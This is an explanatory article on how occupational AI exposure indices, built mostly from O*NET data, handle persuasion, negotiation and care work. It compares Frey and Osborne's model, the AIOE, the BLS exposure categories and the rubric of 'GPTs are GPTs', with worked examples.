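# Do occupational AI exposure indices measure what AI can do in persuasion, negotiation and care?

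## Occupational data, exposure scores and interpersonal work

An AI exposure index scores every occupation on how far AI could assist with or perform its work, but a high score is not a forecast of job loss. Researchers compare the scores with data on wages and job moves, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing its own exposure categories in August 2026.

Persuasion, negotiation and care are awkward cases for these indices because the results depend on how other people respond, such as whether a debtor agrees to pay, two parties settle on terms or a patient feels less distress. Most indices include no data on those responses. They start from a written description of the job, usually taken from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills, abilities and working conditions of more than 900 occupations. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact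 of AI within the O*NET System*, examined 19 core studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O*NET data.

### How O*NET describes a job

The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) explains that O*NET describes occupations, which are broader than jobs or positions at one employer. O*NET OnLine's *Mental Health Counselors* entry covers behavior analysts, case managers and therapists, so an index built on it gives all of them the same score.

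| Part of the entry | What it holds | Example for mental health counselors |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | Duties specific to one occupation | Assess patients for risk of suicide attempts (importance 95 out of 100) |
| Work activities | General kinds of behavior that many occupations share | Assisting and Caring for Others (97) |
| Abilities | Natural talents and capabilities that affect performance | Oral Comprehension (97) |
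| Skills | Skills that people can use across different jobs, among others | Social Perceptiveness (100) |
| Work context | The conditions of the work | 88% of respondents have face-to-face discussions every day |

Task statements are the most specific part of the O*NET database. Release 31.0, from August 2026, has 18,838 of them, each tied to one occupation, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*. A task is core if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3.0; the rest are supplemental. The other parts of the database use the same vocabulary for all occupations, so an index can compare a counselor with a roofer item by item. For counselors, occupational experts supplied the task statements, while analysts rated the skills and abilities, according to My Next Move's *Data sources for Mental Health Counselors*.

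O*NET rates persuasion and negotiation both as skills and as work activities, and the scores differ. Counselors score 66 on the skill Persuasion, defined as persuading others to change their minds or behavior, but 27 on the work activity Selling or Influencing Others, defined as convincing people to buy goods "or to otherwise change their minds or actions". For negotiation, they score 50 on the skill but 76 on the activity Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others. Wording probably explains much of this, since few counselors sell anything and the negotiation activity also includes handling complaints and grievances. Still, an index builder who uses activities instead of skills changes how much persuasion weighs in a counselor's score before making any judgement about AI.

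O*NET has no separate skill for care. The closest are Social Perceptiveness and Service Orientation, the latter defined as actively looking for ways to help people. O*NET also has a work activity called Assisting and Caring for Others, but its definition combines emotional support with medical attention and personal assistance. Counselors score 97 on this activity and personal care aides 99, according to O*NET OnLine's *Personal Care Aides*. The aides' tasks include driving clients to appointments and preparing their meals. Counseling, which a chatbot could at least attempt, therefore scores almost the same as a job that includes physical work.

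O*NET task statements sometimes mention persuasion, negotiation or care explicitly. The tasks listed for *Bill and Account Collectors* on O*NET OnLine include "Persuade customers to pay amounts due" and "Negotiate credit extensions when necessary", and 78% of respondents in that occupation deal with unpleasant or angry people every day. The task statements for counselors never use the words "persuade" or "negotiate", so a rater has to infer persuasion from verbs such as "encourage" and "guide". None of the 52 entries in O*NET's abilities list, which runs from Oral Comprehension to Night Vision, names persuasion, negotiation or care.

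Work context may matter more than index builders have assumed, because software that talks or writes can most easily take over contact that already happens by phone or screen. O*NET plans to expand its work context section from 57 elements to 81, including new ones on remote work and digital collaboration, according to O*NET's *What's New?*.

### From a job description to one number

Most indices follow the same route, which Putka and colleagues set out in stages. The researchers first fix what "AI" means, for instance a language model or a list of applications. They then score its bearing on small units of work, such as tasks or abilities. Finally they average those scores up to the occupation:

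occupation score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the score of one task or ability and w is its weight, which often comes from O*NET's importance ratings. The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) of Felten, Raj and Seamans averages over abilities. *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, averages over tasks, and counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time needed to do it.

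Averaging task scores treats an interpersonal task as one item among many. O*NET OnLine lists 15 tasks for bill collectors, one of which is about persuading customers to pay and another about negotiating credit extensions. As an illustration, an index that weighted all 15 equally and gave those two a 0 and the rest a 1 would score the occupation 13/15, or 0.87. If an AI system then learned to persuade debtors to pay as well as a good collector does, the score would rise by only 0.07, even though employers hire collectors to get debtors to pay.

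Importance weights do not fix this. Among the counselors' tasks, filling out client paperwork and assessing the risk of suicide both have an importance rating of 95, so an importance-weighted average counts them equally. Those ratings may well be accurate, since a clinic that neglects its records is in serious trouble. But a task can be important without being the purpose of the job, and O*NET does not rate how central a task is to that purpose.

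Putka and colleagues also object to the averaging, because performance in a job may not be the sum of its parts and simple aggregation ignores how tasks depend on one another. They add that a focus on tasks leaves out contextual performance, the behavior outside the listed duties that keeps an organisation working, such as helping colleagues. They expect AI to affect this behavior less than it affects tasks, though they have not measured this, and so suspect that existing research overstates how much of a job AI can automate or augment. For interpersonal work, scores could also understate what AI can do, if raters mark tasks down because they assume that persuading or comforting someone takes a human.

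### What "exposure" can mean

Readers can easily read too much into an exposure score, such as one for a collector's task of persuading a customer to pay.

AI offers a debt collector *potential help* if it could draft letters or suggest what to say on the phone, and most theoretical indices are meant to measure this. It has the *capability* if its own letters or calls get people to pay in a test. *Deployable capability* requires AI to perform at least as well as a competent worker on the outcome the job exists for, under conditions in which an organisation could use the system. For the collector, that means recovering money from real debtors, within debt collection law and at a cost the firm would accept. *Adoption* is actual use, which can fall short of capability if a cautious firm doesn't use a good system, or exceed it if a firm installs a system that recovers less than its staff did.

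None of the four implies the next. A firm benefits if a collector spends half as long on a letter, even if the letter persuades no more people than before. The time criterion suits counseling even less well, because halving the length of a session is no gain if the client leaves as distressed as before.

Many occupational exposure indices don't separate augmentation from automation. In *augmentation*, AI helps a person who remains responsible for the decisions. In *automation*, the system interprets the situation, chooses the next step and carries it out without human approval. The difference matters in interpersonal work because, for example, a customer may respond differently to a debt collector using an AI-written script than to an automated caller.

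### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

Official statistics now use these scores directly. When preparing employment projections, Bureau of Labor Statistics researchers had already used the AIOE, and later the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, to identify the occupations that generative AI seemed most likely to affect. On August 27, 2026, the Bureau released its 2025–35 projections together with *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a product for career planners that places each of 831 occupations in a low, moderate, high or very high exposure group.

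The categories combine five sources. Three of them are theoretical:

- the AIOE, for which survey respondents judged whether ten AI applications relate to workplace abilities;
- *GPTs are GPTs*, in which people and the model GPT-4 judged tasks;
- *Generative AI and Firm Values*, by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the framework of *GPTs are GPTs* to O*NET tasks.

The other two draw on chat logs. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic calculate "observed exposure" from use of the company's Claude models. Tomlinson, Jaffe, Wang, Counts and Suri of Microsoft match Copilot conversations to O*NET's intermediate work activities, a level of detail between tasks and broad activities.

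The Bureau puts the five sources on one scale by converting each source's scores to percentile ranks. Each rank gives only the share of occupations that scored lower. The Bureau takes the median rank across the three theoretical sources and the median across the two log-based ones, and a clustering algorithm groups the occupations by those two medians. Some sources don't cover every occupation, so the Bureau predicted 211 of the 4,155 ranks from the remaining data.

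The five measures are not fully independent. *Generative AI and Firm Values* borrows its framework from *GPTs are GPTs*, and two of the three theoretical sources can easily determine the median. Anthropic's measure counts Claude use on a task only if the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings class that task as theoretically exposed. If the 2023 raters thought a language model was no use for persuading customers to pay, Claude use on that task would not count, however frequent it was. All five measures draw on abilities, tasks or intermediate work activities, and none uses O*NET's skill ratings, which include Persuasion, Negotiation and Social Perceptiveness.

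The Bureau says its exposure categories are purely relative, so "very high" means high compared with other occupations. They do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, estimate the probability of adoption or the replacement of workers, or separate automation from augmentation. TechInformed reported that 206 occupations fall in the top group, including customer service representatives and web developers. The Bureau projects that by 2035 employment will fall 5% for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4% for web developers.

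The Bureau states that its theoretical sources are based on AI capabilities available by mid-2023, three years before the categories came out. The log-based sources may overrepresent early adopters, and they do not show whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job. Most of the five sources cover only language, not image or video generation. All five treat an occupation as a set of independent parts and do not account for bottlenecks, where one task that AI cannot do holds up the rest.

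These caveats fit poorly with the Bureau's explanation of its labels. The Bureau says "Low" generally indicates that an occupation's requirements do not match well with the "current capabilities" of AI models, and that language models have not been observed doing many of its tasks. But the theoretical half of the evidence for that is at least three years old. An occupation that consists mostly of talking to people could rank low because AI cannot do the work, because raters in 2023 believed it could not, or just because few people in the occupation had tried a chatbot, and the label does not show which.

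### Judging descriptions or testing systems

There are two rival ways to find out whether AI can do a piece of interpersonal work. One is to have a person or a language model read a task description, such as "Negotiate credit extensions when necessary", and judge whether AI could help. The other is to have an AI system negotiate with people and compare its results with those of a human baseline, meaning people who do the same work in the test.

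Judges using a rubric can rate every occupation in the database within weeks, whereas nobody is going to run 18,838 trials. But Putka and colleagues point out that people who know a job well often know too little about AI to rate it, while AI experts often know too little about the job. Averaging many ratings cancels out individual errors but not errors the raters share. To address this, Putka and colleagues propose a suite of 16 indices for O*NET, most of them in pairs for automation and augmentation, with several language models as the raters. A language model can draw on knowledge of both the job and the technology, and the ratings would be easy to update, but they would still be judgements about a written description.

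Tests measure the outcome directly, but only for the system, people and setting that the experimenters chose. A chatbot that out-argues unpaid volunteers may not match a professional, and the results of a trial in one firm may not hold in others.

Chat logs fall between the two. They record that people brought a task to an AI system, and sometimes whether the exchange seemed to succeed. They seldom record what happened to the debtor or the patient afterwards.

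If raters mark a persuasion task as beyond AI and a field trial then finds that an AI caller recovers as much money as the staff, the trial is better evidence, at least for that firm's debtors. The results are harder to interpret when raters mark a task as exposed and a trial goes badly. The raters may have been wrong, or the trial may have used a weak model or a poor set-up, and it usually takes another trial to tell which.

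## Indices built from O*NET skills and abilities

Exposure indices built from O*NET's ratings of skills, abilities or general work activities differ in whether heavy interpersonal demands raise or lower a job's score. These demands lowered the score in the best-known early index because its builders thought computers could not persuade or console anyone. In the AIOE they mostly raise it, as a side effect of the builders' choice of O*NET list.

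### Social skill as a bottleneck

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013, often cited in its 2017 journal version) estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They argued that machines could already do almost any task given enough data, unless an "engineering bottleneck" stood in the way. The three bottlenecks they named were perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, the last of which covered negotiation, persuasion and care.

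Frey and Osborne began by hand-labeling 70 occupations with a group of machine learning researchers. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about and read the O*NET tasks and job description for each. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0. Clergy, registered nurses, lawyers, childcare workers, and marriage and family therapists got a 0. Loan officers, credit analysts and cashiers got a 1. Putka and colleagues point out that labeling whole occupations skipped the usual step of scoring smaller units of work first.

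Frey and Osborne then described every occupation with nine O*NET ratings that matched the bottlenecks. Four cover social intelligence: the skills Social Perceptiveness, Negotiation and Persuasion, and the work activity Assisting and Caring for Others. The other five cover dexterity, cramped work spaces, originality and knowledge of the fine arts. For all but the work-space item, they used O*NET's "level" ratings, which express how much of a skill the job requires, rather than its importance ratings.

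Finally, a classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the labels go with the nine ratings. It computes a number f from an occupation's ratings and converts it into a probability:

P(computerisable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of zero gives an automation probability of 0.5, and a higher f gives a higher probability. The function f is a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method that doesn't give each rating a fixed weight, so one rating may matter only when another is high. Frey and Osborne ran the classifier on all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled, so that it could correct mistakes in their labels. They had labelled waiters and waitresses 0, but the classifier gave them a probability of 0.94. Occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 formed the high-risk group, which made up 47% of US employment.

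The classifier learned from the labels that high social ratings go with low risk, since therapists and chief executives had high ratings and were labelled 0. Nobody set that relationship by hand. Low-risk occupations averaged 48 on Persuasion and 44 on Negotiation, medium-risk ones 35 and 33, and high-risk ones 32 and 30. The social ratings therefore distinguish low-risk occupations from the rest but barely separate medium-risk from high-risk ones.

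To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations, predicted the other half and repeated this for 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while a simpler linear model scored 0.827. This is good evidence that the labels fit the ratings, but not that the labels are right. The labels and the list of bottlenecks both drew on the same workshop at Oxford's engineering department. If the people there were wrong about persuasion, the labels and the choice of ratings would share the error, and the classifier would score just as well.

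The social bottleneck is also weaker in Frey and Osborne's model than in their argument, because a high social rating is one of nine inputs and cannot by itself rule out a high probability of computerisation. The model gives mental health counselors a probability of 0.0048 and home health aides 0.39, but personal care aides 0.74. Bill and account collectors, whose O*NET tasks include persuading customers to pay, get 0.95. Frey and Osborne noticed the same pattern among cashiers and telemarketers, and explained that such jobs involve interaction without needing much social intelligence. That is plausible for cashiers but harder to accept for telemarketers, whose job is to persuade strangers. The telemarketers' case suggests that O*NET's level ratings may reflect how much skill employers accept more than how much results depend on it.

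### Speech in place of persuasion in the AIOE

The AIOE has no bottlenecks. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, restate how they built it in 2021 and adapt it to language models. They took ten AI applications that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had been tracking. Three deal with text (reading comprehension, translation and language modeling) and two with sound (recognising speech and recognising instrumental tracks). Three involve images: recognising them, generating them and answering questions about them. The other two are games, one kind abstract strategy and the other real-time video. Crowd workers rated how closely each application relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities; the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small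 paid jobs. The rest is arithmetic:

Aⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + x₁₀ⱼ

AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

xᵢⱼ is the rated link between application i and ability j, and Aⱼ is the total exposure of that ability. Lⱼₖ and Iⱼₖ are O*NET's ratings of how prevalent and important ability j is in occupation k.

Persuasion, Negotiation and Social Perceptiveness are O*NET skills, not abilities, so this sum excludes them. Oral Comprehension, Oral Expression and various reasoning abilities stand in for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Oral Expression has an exposure of 8 and Arm-Hand Steadiness an exposure of 2. A job in which both have equal weight scores 5, and one in which Oral Expression has three times the weight scores (3 × 8 + 2) / 4, or 6.5. A mediator would therefore score high for talking all day, while physical work would lower a care aide's score. Neither score measures whether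 the talk settles the dispute or calms the patient.

For the language version, Felten and colleagues gave language modeling a weight of 1 and the other nine applications, including video games, a weight of 0. This barely changed the scores, and the new ones correlate with the old at 0.979. The most likely reason is that both versions mainly separate desk work from physical work. If so, they would probably do little to distinguish one kind of talking from another.

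The rankings show how far the AIOE departs from the bottleneck approach on interpersonal jobs.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of computerisation | Rank in the original AIOE | Rank in the language version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | outside the top 20 | 1 |
| Clinical, counseling and school psychologists | 0.0047 | 12 | 20 |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | 0.06 | 20 | 16 |
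| Judges and magistrates | 0.40 | 6 | 17 |
| Purchasing agents (except wholesale, retail and farm products) | 0.77 | 4 | outside the top 20 |

The columns measure different things, so a low probability and a high rank don't strictly contradict each other. Frey and Osborne estimated whether machines could do an entire job. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" to stay neutral between substitution and augmentation, and they describe both for telemarketers, with a model that prompts the caller and a bot that makes the call. Psychologists could rank high because AI will write their reports. Still, the two indices give opposite impressions of whether AI can mediate a dispute, and neither team observed an AI system attempting it.

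Purchasing agents score high under both approaches, and so do telemarketers when the AIOE counts only language modeling. Telemarketers do so for opposite reasons: the bottleneck approach puts the job at risk because it supposedly needs little social skill, while the language version of the AIOE ranks it first because the work consists of language.

The AIOE also relies on old data, which the Bureau dates to 2020, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Felten and colleagues can reweight the index's ten applications, as they did for language modeling. But none of the ten is persuasion, negotiation or emotional support, so the index has no obvious way to reflect a large improvement in AI bargaining.

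### Human contact as a protection

Several later indices reintroduce interpersonal work and treat it as protecting or complementing the worker. In each, the researchers chose the direction of this effect themselves.

Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, add a complementarity index to the AIOE. High complementarity means that AI is more likely to support workers than to displace them. Most of the items come from O*NET's work context section and include face-to-face discussions, physical proximity, responsibility for other people's health and the consequence of an error. The index also includes how much preparation an occupation requires. Judges, for example, have both high exposure and high complementarity. The index includes no persuasion or negotiation skills. It measures the setting in which people meet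 and what is at stake there, so a counselor's in-person meetings with clients raise the score regardless of what happens in them.

Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT go further with their EPOCH index, named for five groups of human capabilities: empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. Because the index defines these capabilities as human, it counts work that draws on empathy as human-intensive, and no test of a machine's empathy could change that unless the index itself changed.

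For *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023), Pew Research Center analysts used their collective judgement to sort O*NET's 41 work activities into 16 with high exposure, 16 with medium and 9 with low. For each occupation, they averaged the importance ratings within each group and divided each average by the sum of the three. Mechanical drafters, for instance, average 3.28 on the high-exposure activities, 2.88 on the medium ones and 2.16 on the low ones, so the high group's share is 3.28 / 8.32, or 0.39. The quarter of occupations with the largest high-exposure shares count as most exposed.

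This procedure gives a single judgement about care or negotiation more influence than it seems to have. One extra point of importance for an activity raises its group's average by 1/9 in the low group but only 1/16 in the high group. Moving Assisting and Caring for Others from one group to the other would therefore change the scores of nurses and counselors more than a correction to most other activities would.

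Pew Research Center's analysts examined skills only after they had ranked the occupations. They grouped persuasion and negotiation with five other skills, such as instructing and coordination, as social skills. They found that 26% of workers in the most exposed jobs work where social skills matter more, compared with 59% for fundamental skills such as critical thinking. Because the analysts' own sorting of activities determined which jobs counted as exposed, these figures are not evidence that AI is bad at work that relies on social skills.

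Steele (2024) stays closest to Frey and Osborne. In a draft covering 867 jobs, she marks O*NET's 41 activities for bottlenecks that include "theory of mind", the ability to work out what another person thinks or feels. She then runs the estimates under two assumptions about how severe the bottlenecks are, one of which treats manual work as more protected. Varying the assumption is better than leaving it unstated, but experiments are needed to show whether theory of mind still limits machines.

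### How the 2013 argument has held up

*The Future of Employment* based its case for a social bottleneck on the state of chatbots at the time. Frey and Osborne wrote that computers struggled to recognise natural human emotion in real time and struggled even more to respond to it intelligently, even in text-only conversations. Their evidence was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which a judge chats with a program and a person and tries to tell which is which. The programs kept failing, and Frey and Osborne thought this was because they lacked the common-sense knowledge that people have but cannot easily put into words.

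This was a fair description of chatbots in 2013, but it left a gap in the argument about persuasion, negotiation and care, because a program doesn't have to pass for human to get a debtor to pay. Frey and Osborne's own theory also weakened the argument, since they expected computers to do well wherever the criteria for success are quantifiable and easy to evaluate. Bargaining over a price fits that description well, and so does debt collection, where the firm knows exactly how much it recovered. Care fits it less well, because a client's relief is harder to measure than a payment. Frey and Osborne reported that one company's automated phone system cut costs by 60 to 80% compared with an outsourced call centre, but they treated this as progress in user interfaces, not as evidence that the social bottleneck was weakening.

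Ten years later, Frey and Osborne revised their argument in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accept that AI may be able to replace people in many virtual settings, which makes any task that can be done remotely potentially open to automation. They mention that Walmart already used AI to negotiate prices with some vendors. In their view, people will keep the work that depends on meeting in person or on a long relationship. They cite Amazon, which kept human account managers for large brands such as Nestlé and left smaller contracts to AI. They suggest that the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate.

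That is a large retreat, though they maintain that the 2013 bottlenecks will continue to constrain automation unless there are major breakthroughs. They also doubted that larger models would add much, but later models have improved more than they expected. They published no new probabilities with the essay, so their automation probability for mental health counselors is still 0.0048, even for those who work entirely by video call.

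In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) conclude that language models and emotion recognition have narrowed the social bottleneck, but they still sort occupations by the original probabilities to compare them with later employment. Their main evidence for the narrowing is a University of Geneva study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, against about 56% for people. They also cite work that found ChatGPT's answers to medical questions more neutral than those of human respondents, with less language of hope and reassurance.

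These results undercut the strong form of the 2013 claim, that machines cannot make sense of emotions. They are weaker evidence that a model can do a counselor's job, because the test only requires choosing the best response to an upset colleague from set answers, while a counselor has to produce a response, see how the person reacts and try again. The strong claim still appears in policy writing. The European Training Foundation (2026), an EU agency, states that AI still cannot perform tasks that need emotional intelligence and complex human interaction, and calls socio-emotional skills uniquely human. The Geneva scores alone show that this is too sweeping.

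Starting from skills also has a weakness that better models would not fix. O*NET's ratings describe how people do a job now, but Frey and Osborne stress that engineers rarely automate work by copying the worker. Cities replaced lamplighters with electric lights, later switched on from substations, rather than with robots that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Similarly, a lender might recover more money with a well-timed message and an easy payment plan than with any amount of Social Perceptiveness.

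### When AI can't, and when people want a person

Frey and Osborne's reasons for treating human contact as protection against automation have changed since 2013. Their original bottleneck was purely about engineering, and they said they made no predictions about public acceptance or regulation. By 2023 their case relied heavily on trust, the value of meeting in person, and companies' fear that a model that makes things up could damage their reputation. Making things up is still a technical fault, but trust depends partly on what customers want.

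The two explanations call for different evidence. If parties to a dispute reach worse settlements with an AI mediator than with a human, the AI lacks capability, and the next model might fix that. If they reach equally good settlements but many of them refuse to use an AI mediator, the obstacle is preference. A better model might not remove it, though a lower price or familiarity could. The law may also require a human to sign off, whatever the parties want. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the field, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that exposure measures gauge whether automation is feasible but leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide how likely and how fast adoption is.

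That criticism fits the AIOE well. The protective indices have nearly the opposite problem, because they include some of those factors but combine them with capability in a single number. In the IMF index, the consequence of an error is mostly a reason for people to want a human in charge, while physical proximity is partly a limit on software without a body. EPOCH's inclusion of empathy could mean that machines lack it or that empathy from a machine is worth less to the person receiving it.

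A preference for dealing with humans also doesn't protect all interpersonal jobs equally. Therapy clients can leave a chatbot, and experiments on emotional support can measure how many would. Debtors can't choose who calls them, so debt collectors' jobs are safe only as long as humans collect more money than AI does.

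## Indices built by rating O*NET task statements

Unlike O*NET's abilities, its task statements sometimes explicitly mention persuasion or negotiation, so raters assessing each statement could judge directly whether AI can do such work. In the most influential index of this kind, however, the instructions to raters determined much of the answer before the rating began.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set out those instructions as a rubric, a fixed set of rules for labelling tasks. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the journal *Science* published a short version in 2024. Cohere, an AI company, says in its post *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) that the IMF and the European Parliament have cited the paper's scores and that proposals in the US Senate refer to them.

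### Half the time, at equal quality

Raters applied the halving test to each task, on the condition that quality did not fall, and recorded the result as a label.

| Label | Meaning | Value in beta (β) |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Neither the model nor software built on it would halve the time at equal quality | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone, through an interface such as ChatGPT, would halve the time | 1 |
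| E2 | The model alone would not, but software that someone could build on it would | 0.5 |

Raters labeled tasks that need image tools E3, but these are counted as E2 in the analysis. An occupation's β is the average value of its tasks. The lowest version of the measure, alpha (α), counts only E1 tasks, and the highest, zeta (ζ), counts E1 and E2 tasks in full. Measured by β, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

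Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could easily interpret it, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

Under the rubric, raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise who had a laptop, a microphone, speakers and access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model took text as input and produced text, could handle about 2,000 words of context, and knew nothing about the past year unless someone supplied the information. At the time of labelling, ChatGPT offered GPT-3.5 models, although the authors had already seen GPT-4. An hour of mediation produces far more than 2,000 words, so a rater in early 2023 had good reason to doubt that such a model could follow it.

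Raters also had the instruction "When in doubt, you should default to E0." A rater who was unsure whether AI could calm an anxious patient therefore gave the same label as one who was certain it couldn't. This rule keeps the index conservative overall, but it lowers scores most where raters know least, and the published scores don't separate uncertain E0 labels from confident ones.

### The clauses on human contact

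Several clauses in the rubric largely decide how interpersonal tasks come out:

- Tasks that need "a high degree of human interaction (for example, in-person demonstrations)" are E0.
- Writing and answering emails is E1, including emails that negotiate, "but only if the negotiation is via written correspondence".
- "Provide counsel on issues" is E2.
- Language models and systems built on them "cannot do anything that legally requires a human", so such tasks are E0.
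- Tools "cannot make any decisions that might impact human livelihood", such as hiring or grading, though they can make recommendations.

These clauses have different justifications. The negotiation clause separates text from speech because the assumed model handled only text, a limit that AI systems have since overcome. The legal clause concerns what is permitted, which a new law could change without any change in the technology. The clause on human interaction has no stated reason. It might reflect a limit on what the model could do, a belief that people want to deal with a person, or the fact that a chatbot has no body. Users of the index can't tell why a task was scored zero.

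The rubric's clauses also conflict. It lists "inform anyone of any information via any written or spoken medium" as an E1 task. Explaining to patients how a blood sample will be taken fits that description, but it also involves a good deal of human interaction, which counts towards E0. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) compares the original GPT-4 labels with new ones and gives examples of such cases. GPT-4 labelled a phlebotomist's task of explaining collection procedures E1. It labelled "Negotiate bargaining agreements", a task of compensation and benefits managers, E2, even though the rubric's only clause on negotiation covers written correspondence. So the clauses strongly favour E0 for spoken interpersonal work, but they don't always produce it.

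### What one label does to β

Take an invented housing mediator with five equally weighted tasks.

| Task | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a settlement with both parties in a meeting | E0 | 0 |
| Inspect the property in dispute | E0 | 0 |
| Write to both parties to confirm the terms | E1 | 1 |
| Search the organisation's files for similar cases | E2 | 0.5 |
| Advise a tenant on the options | E2 | 0.5 |

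β = (0 + 0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.4

Suppose a rater decides that AI can handle the spoken negotiation and relabels that task from E0 to E1. β becomes 3 / 5, or 0.6. This one judgement moves the mediator from the occupations with less than half of their work exposed to those with more than half.

The published scores give O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. If negotiation were the mediator's only core task, β would be 2 / 6 before the change and 4 / 6 after it, so the same relabelling would double the score. That better reflects what a mediator is for, but it depends on O*NET listing few other core tasks. Eloundou and colleagues also tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings and found no significant change in their results.

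### Where the raters got stuck

Humans and GPT-4 both applied the rubric. The human raters were the authors and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI's alignment work. They mostly labelled O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, which are short descriptions that many occupations share, and they usually did not know which occupation they were rating. GPT-4 labelled every task and was given the occupation for each.

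Hiding the occupation from raters is a bigger problem for interpersonal work than for most other work. Ratings under the rubric depend on whether a conversation happens in writing or in person, and a rater who sees only the activity often can't tell. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which casino cashiers do face to face and online merchants do by computer.

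People and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task is E1, but the correlation between their labels was only 0.22. People put about 15% of tasks in E1 and GPT-4 about 14%, so random labels at those rates would already agree about 75% of the time. Across all three labels, people and GPT-4 agreed on 65.6% of tasks, while GPT-4 agreed with itself on 76% when the researchers reworded the rubric slightly. Human and GPT-4 scores match much more closely for whole occupations, as one would expect if many of the disagreements cancel out in the average.

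Labeling errors may not all cancel out. Eloundou and colleagues report that people and the model tended to get "stuck" on three kinds of task, two of them interpersonal. The first is meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits or expectations before AI could help. The second is decisions and counseling, where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy. The third is tasks that existing software already handles, such as making reservations. They did not examine the disagreements rigorously and give no separate agreement figure for these tasks, so the 65.6% agreement rate probably overstates the reliability of the labels on negotiation and counseling.

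Both interpersonal sticking points concern adoption and preference, not capability, yet they fed into a score that the authors describe as technical.

"GPTs are GPTs" regresses exposure on O*NET's ten "basic" skills plus programming, which was added because the models were already known to be able to code. The regression leaves out Persuasion, Negotiation and Social Perceptiveness, so it doesn't test whether occupations that need more persuasion or empathy score lower. The closest skills it includes are Active Listening and Speaking. Both are associated with higher exposure in the human-rated β (coefficients of 0.21 and 0.13, compared with 0.47 for Writing and 0.62 for Programming), but, as with the speech abilities in the AIOE, this is weak evidence about persuasion.

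The human raters gave public relations specialists a β of 80.6%, the fourth highest of any occupation. Much of that job is trying to change what people think of a client, but specialists do it mostly in writing. Collectors who try to change debtors' minds by phone do similar work, but the rubric treats phone conversations as beyond AI.

### Does "equal quality" mean anything here?

The full rubric counts work as equivalent in quality if a reviewer could not tell whether the worker had help from a language model. The rubric's summary requires only that a third party, typically the recipient, "would not notice or care". These tests are sensible for a task like summarizing a contract.

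The rubric's criteria fit a collection letter less well. A reviewer might be unable to tell an AI letter from a collector's own, but the AI letter could still bring in less money. When the task is to comfort someone, the recipient may care a great deal whether a machine wrote the message, even if they could not have guessed. The rubric also doesn't count better results. If AI suggestions helped a negotiator win better prices in the same number of hours, the task would stay at E0.

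Time is no easier to pin down, because the rubric doesn't fix the unit of work. Imagine a collector who makes 40 calls in an eight-hour day and gets 8 debtors to pay, which is one hour per payment. An AI caller phones 400 debtors, 20 of them pay, and a member of staff spends one hour supervising it. Staff time per payment has fallen from 60 minutes to 3. The success rate per call has fallen from 20% to 5%. If the task is a call, quality has dropped and the label is E0. If the task is a recovered debt, the label is E1 or E2. (The firm would also want to know how many of the 380 who refused would have paid a person.)

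The phrase can have a clear meaning for interpersonal work once someone fixes the outcome and the unit, such as staff hours per debt recovered or per client whose distress falls by a set amount, with the success rate held constant. But a rater then needs to know the success rates, and no task statement contains them. Care is also difficult to rate because time is sometimes part of the product. A visitor who spends half an hour with a lonely client instead of an hour has not provided the same company more efficiently.

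Eloundou and colleagues have a reply to much of this. They present exposure as an estimate of "the technical capacity to make human labor more efficient", without distinguishing whether AI helps workers or replaces them, and state that a high score does not mean AI could do the tasks alone. On that reading, an E0 for face-to-face negotiation means only that AI would not halve the time the task takes the negotiator, which leaves open whether AI can negotiate.

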